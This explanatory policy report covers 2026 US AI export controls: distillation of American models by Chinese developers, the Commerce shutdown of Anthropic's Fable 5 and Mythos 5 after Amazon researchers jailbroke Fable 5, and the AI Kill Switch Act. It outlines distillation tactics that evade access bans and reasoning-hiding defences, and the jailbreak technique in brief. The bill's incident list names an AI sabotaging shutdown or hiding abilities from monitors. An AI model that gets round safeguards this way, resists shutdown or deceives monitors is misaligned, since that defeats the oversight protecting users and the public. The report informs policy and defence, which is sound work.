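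It is uncertain whether BIS has legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over remote computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale thinks BIS's support for the bill suggests that the agency believed it needed new powers, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the Commerce Department was reluctant. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

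China's Foreign Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two governments and that China would take "necessary measures" in response.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, an anonymous source familiar with the company said that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, and that the rental rule might now delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule's effect on Zhipu is so far only that source's forecast. The rule is very unlikely to have caused the first delay, because it took effect in the month of the planned release and gives existing data centres until February to obtain a licence.

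Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations expects its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027, a year after K3. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe. The rule also applies in Europe, so moving there would help only if BIS grants licences or Moonshot stays under the threshold.

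Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two kinds of restriction affect different stages of a model's development. Pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities from a huge body of text, needs the most chips in one place for a long time, so the rental rule hurts new flagship models most. Post-training refines the model for particular tasks, often with data from other models. Safeguards against distillation mostly slow this stage and the smaller updates that depend on it.

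### How distillation works

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it better predicts the next piece of a text. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the text, and a weaker model (the student) learns to predict it and so to give similar answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

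Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their services in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to distill their models opens accounts under false details or buys access from a reseller. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Anthropic's Claude models through foreign servers. Some of them also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, so a developer can get this data without using Claude itself.

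The distiller then sends the teacher prompts that focus on the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It records the answers, along with any visible reasoning and tool use. It can automatically discard failures if there is a test, such as running the code. It then trains the student on what remains. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training rewards the successful attempts.

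DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 demonstrates how well this works. Its researchers used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to train smaller models from other developers. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. The researchers also trained the same Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a stronger model to copy. That took much more computation, and the model solved 47%.

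### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mostly sought examples of coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

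DeepSeek's count is far smaller than MiniMax's, but it is almost a fifth of the number of examples in the R1 experiment. The value of such data depends on what the distiller asked and how carefully it selected the answers. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check this without the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

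Seven months later, in September, Anthropic reported a much larger number, nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. The two reports cover different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so the reports don't show how much distillation grew.

The Chinese companies have denied the accusations or not commented, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news item. Moonshot gave the most specific denial, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3 had improved because of original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes could explain much of the improvement even if Moonshot also used Claude's answers. A person familiar with Moonshot has since told Reuters that the company now distils Google's and Meta's models, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's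 have become harder to use.

Not all the evidence comes from the American developers. GSMinfo also describes a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones. The review supports the general accusation of copying better than it supports any specific claim.

Critics reply that American developers also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the moral complaint against distillation but does not affect whether distillation narrows the American lead.

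### Countermeasures

In April 2026 the White House took up the developers' complaint and accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July Bessent threatened sanctions. Treasury sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they usually freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it at all.

The developers had restricted Chinese customers long before. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. But a block by location doesn't affect a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also excludes customers who would never have distilled anything,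 and it does little to stop someone who uses a reseller and hides their identity.

To address this weakness, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag requests that look like attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies, but the reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot also suggest that the defences are working.

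Anthropic expects that attackers will find ways around the safeguards. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions improved them a great deal. Coding is particularly hard to protect. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's machine, the customer has to see the action, so a distiller can record the whole sequence. ChinaTalk considers this the most worrying gap, because a model that codes well can also help with cyberattacks and with building better models.

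### What distillation cannot transfer

A developer that distills another company's model gets only the model's text, not its weights, so it needs a capable model of its own to train. The smaller that model is and the weaker its pretraining, the less it can learn from good answers. Distillation also doesn't supply the computing power needed to pretrain a model or serve it to millions of users.

A model trained on another model's answers learns only what the examples cover. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its confident style and gained little factual knowledge. They improved mainly on tasks well represented in the training examples. The R1 experiment shows that training on worked reasoning passes on far more than style,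 although mathematics suits the method because each problem has a checkable answer.

Distillation also helps a developer stay close to the model it copies much more than it helps the developer overtake it. Reinforcement learning can improve the student model further, but that again takes chips and well-designed practice tasks. DeepSeek's researchers likewise concluded from their own experiment that progress beyond the present frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

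### Measuring the lead

Most estimates of the American lead in months measure how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. The estimates differ because they use different tests and compare different models.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch measures the gap using public release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

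The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Much cyber work is coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States and has gained most from American models. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability. In the institute's joint browser tests with CAISI, for instance, the leading American models often took full control of the target, while Kimi K3 never did.

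CAISI's spring 2026 figure of about eight months applies to one model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, across several fields, and depends on the benchmarks CAISI chose. Developers can prepare for well-known tests, so the gap tends to be larger on less familiar ones.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months assumes, hypothetically, that Chinese developers could learn nothing from American work. It builds on a calculation, described by ChinaTalk, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how computing power has related to model ability in the past, IFP infers that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from the R1 experiment, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up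 about 6.5 of those months.

A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling gains the same amount of time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4, or about 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation then equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours can compare the effect to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best publicly released models of each country, on an index of many benchmarks | About 7 months on average since 2023 |
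| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek's V4 Pro and earlier American models, in several fields | About 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | Overall lag at present | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, using IFP's calculation | Expected lag if China could not follow American work | 13 to 14 months |

IFP's result fits the gap that Epoch finds, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to it, but this doesn't prove that distillation explains the difference. Chinese developers also read American research, buy training data more cheaply a few months after American firms do, and may steal secrets. They may also use their chips more efficiently, though ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, since developers with more computing power can run more experiments. The distillation estimate is based on few experiments, so the figure of 13 to 14 months is much less certain than the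 figure of six to seven.

The gap may have grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, and the best American model scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese scores slightly. The difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and the nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware mentions is a projection of what the new restrictions could do. These figures don't establish whether the lead is large enough for the United States to slow down safely.

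### Does denial work?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban on chip sales would push China to build its own industry, whereas sales keep its developers dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China the chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes both positions. Each man's company would gain from the policy he favours, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

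The events of 2026 count against part of Huang's argument. Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports to protect its own chipmakers. It was pursuing self-reliance whether or not American chips were on sale. Huang could answer that Beijing had already learned from the 2022 controls not to depend on American suppliers. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and he now puts its share of AI processors there at effectively zero. If the controls are why Beijing turned away from American chips, they did speed up self-reliance, but selling more chips now would not reverse it.

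China's progress so far is weak evidence of what strict chip controls would do, because the controls have had large gaps. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from August 2025, pointed to Zhipu, which released a strong model about six months after the United States put the company on the Entity List. The piece stressed that the model ran on only eight chips, but those were Nvidia H20s, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will still provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

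Huawei has not yet filled the shortage. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform up to 2 quadrillion operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking many of them. This requires a lot of power, and China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues that electricity is of little use without enough chips and memory, and that China remains far behind in both.

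The shortage of chips has probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. But when a Chinese developer publishes such a method, American companies can apply it to many more chips. The method then lowers the cost of AI everywhere without necessarily closing the gap between the two countries.

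The evidence favours denial for the next year or two, because chips are China's scarcest input and developers there already report delays, but it is weaker for the longer term. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Moonshot, which relied on rented American chips, now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. DeepSeek and Zhipu are already working with Huawei on systems meant to do so.

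## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The limits on chips and copying target Chinese developers, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For more than two weeks, nobody could use Fable 5, even in the United States.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations that defend software could use it.

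### The order of 2 June and the release

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had studied for decades, and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public. It gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix their software before attackers found the same flaws.

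The programme soon caused friction with the government, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

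The administration's published policy was much more relaxed. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The NSA's director would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order says that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing of model releases.

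The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

### Amazon's report and the letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify vulnerabilities in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking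 abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports.

Accounts differ about the next day, Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.

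At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. It risked criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### Why Americans lost access too

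The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models in the United States. But under the deemed-export rule, a German engineer working in Seattle on a visa would have needed a licence to use Fable 5. The rule treats permanent residents like citizens.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship in real time. It could block countries by checking where requests came from, and already blocked foreign adversaries, but a person's location does not reveal their citizenship. Many customers also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic does not deal directly with the people who type the prompts. The letter took effect immediately, so every answer to a foreign user could have been a violation, and Anthropic could comply at once only by turning the models off.

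Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since it made the order's effects obvious to every customer. But the nationality problem was real, and the government also had to deal with it when it later restored some access.

### Two accounts of the danger

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and how the company responded. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former AI czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never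 have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

Anthropic calls the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

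Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later comparison in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code. Because Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese developer, the shutdown would have denied a Chinese intelligence agency very little of what Amazon demonstrated.

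This comparison shows that finding the flaws in Amazon's report took no special ability, but because it covers only those flaws, it can't by itself rule out that the same technique would unlock more dangerous work. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

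The government has offered less evidence that outsiders can check. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

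Some reporting suggested another possible reason for the shutdown: a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and officials feared the group would copy the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the account is true, it would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5.

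Hoefer also distinguishes two standards for controlling a model. The first covers only models that add to what an adversary could already do with other tools. Anthropic's defence relies on this standard, which would make controls rare. The second covers any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer takes this standard seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, but it could apply to nearly every frontier model.

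The administration never published a standard. An official told Axios that other models did not count as threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reason to worry about a bypass that unlocks abilities that weaker models lack, but weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report. On the evidence so far, the bypass alone did not justify a worldwide shutdown. The government may know more than it has made public, but Anthropic says the government never gave it such evidence.

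### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The military could no longer use the models, and neither could contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan report that no American company had received this label before.

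Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still open in mid-June, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He considers the government's legal position weaker in that case than on Fable 5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June controls, writing that every day proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

Hegseth's remark makes a vindictive motive easier to believe but does not prove one. Amazon's warning had nothing to do with the Pentagon contract, and the NSA was reportedly worried about who had access to Mythos. But the dispute had already damaged trust and probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurance that the bypass was minor. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit in June, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

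### The models' return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. This gave more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access to the model, as Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

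On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He explained the decision by citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
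| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with talks on wider access |

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and stops those that look dangerous. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover other techniques.

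Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them usually reaches this margin and not dangerous material. The margin was already wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique got only into the margin. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for these false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worth the disruption to users.

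According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his letter. Their opinion may have helped end the controls, but it makes the original decision harder to defend.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

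- to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

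Much of this resembles the voluntary framework in the June order, although Anthropic announced it after the government had shut down its best models.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against every jailbreak. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a way to score how serious a jailbreak is. Each jailbreak would get scores for how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score high for ease, because the researchers did little more than ask. The draft does not yet include a way to combine the scores, so it would not have settled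 the dispute in June.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need their formal approval, and that no other agency reviewed this one.

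One of the letter's two legal grounds was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Officials feared that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The government could reply that a Chinese or Russian agency would easily evade a rule limited to those countries by hiding its identity, but the same reasoning would allow a worldwide ban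 on almost any online service that a spy might want to use.

The second ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether he had first consulted agencies and notified the public, as the next paragraph of the statute requires. They also asked whether other models had the same ability. Kessler's later testimony suggests that the department had not consulted other agencies.

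Even if both grounds are valid, the government must show that Anthropic exported something. Rozenshtein considers whether the export might be the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. But the weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

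Access is harder to classify as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House apparently also thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act.

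The government could answer that access to a model allows distillation, which can pass on some of the model's abilities. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulation excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a release.

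The comparison is useful but imperfect. By June, Anthropic had already accused Chinese developers of distillation, so it was more than a possibility. But distillation requires a large number of answers, so the danger would justify limits on bulk collection more easily than a licence requirement for every foreign user who sends a single prompt.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government might instead treat particular outputs as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, and the model certainly releases it to the user. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help make or use. This theory would support a requirement to block dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would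 have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were failing to block them, and the two sides disagree about whether they were.

Lawyers differ on how strong the government's case was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because export law has long covered software and intangible technology. Loveless adds that a cautious government would stop a possible export first and study the details later. That argument supports acting quickly, but it does not settle whether the law treats access as an export.

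### The missing control on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models to the export-control list under a new category, 4E091. The rule exempted published weights and made it easier to send closed weights to close allies. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule after announcing its end in May 2025, but BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

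Without the rule, BIS had no category in force that named AI models when it acted against Anthropic, so it sent a letter to that one company. With a listed category, all developers would have known in advance which models BIS controlled, above what threshold and with what exceptions. BIS could have used the category to keep copies of the Mythos 5 weights from foreign persons without interrupting customers' access.

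The rule would still not have covered what BIS tried to control in June, because it applied to model weights and did not address whether answering a prompt is an export. The government lacked a general procedure because the rule was not in force, but the rule would not have made the shutdown clearly lawful. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category for emerging technologies and publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it.

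### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). According to MLex's summary of the complaint in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the Commerce Department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

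Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no court decided in that case whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who says that any company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

The government can therefore try the same approach again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June order's voluntary process. That makes the process less voluntary than it appears in the order. The section of the order that rules out compulsory licensing does so only for the powers in that section, and Lutnick relied on older export law.

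Other developers were already affected. On 26 June another company said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that a White House official said in early August that the government had completed the framework for reviewing models, but that its text was not public.

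### How allies reacted

The controls made no exception for allies. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Days before the shutdown, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the European Union's cybersecurity agency. After the shutdown, the EU had to raise the matter with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

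*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from politicians across Europe, who argued that the shutdown exposed a dangerous dependence. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI.

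The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, took a similar view in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), calling the episode a wake-up call for Europe.

Europe can't quickly replace American models. Its best-known developer, France's Mistral, lags behind the American companies, and the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposed rules would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, thinks that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries instead of trying to match American companies.

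The allies' actions were milder than their words. In late June the EU and several European governments joined the American-led group Pax Silica, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They joined while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. They may have resented depending on the United States but seen no better supplier.

The United States decided alone in June 2026 and restricted its allies along with its rivals, whereas CoCom's members set their controls together during the Cold War. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that this approach may give Washington more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

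### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill written specifically for shutting down AI systems. It would give the Department of Homeland Security its own power to order a shutdown. The Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

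The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS must review these definitions every year. The companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users, or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report any serious incident within 15 days.

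DHS could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
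- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and DHS would have to report to Congress. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order and would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company that receives the order, not to customers such as Legion.

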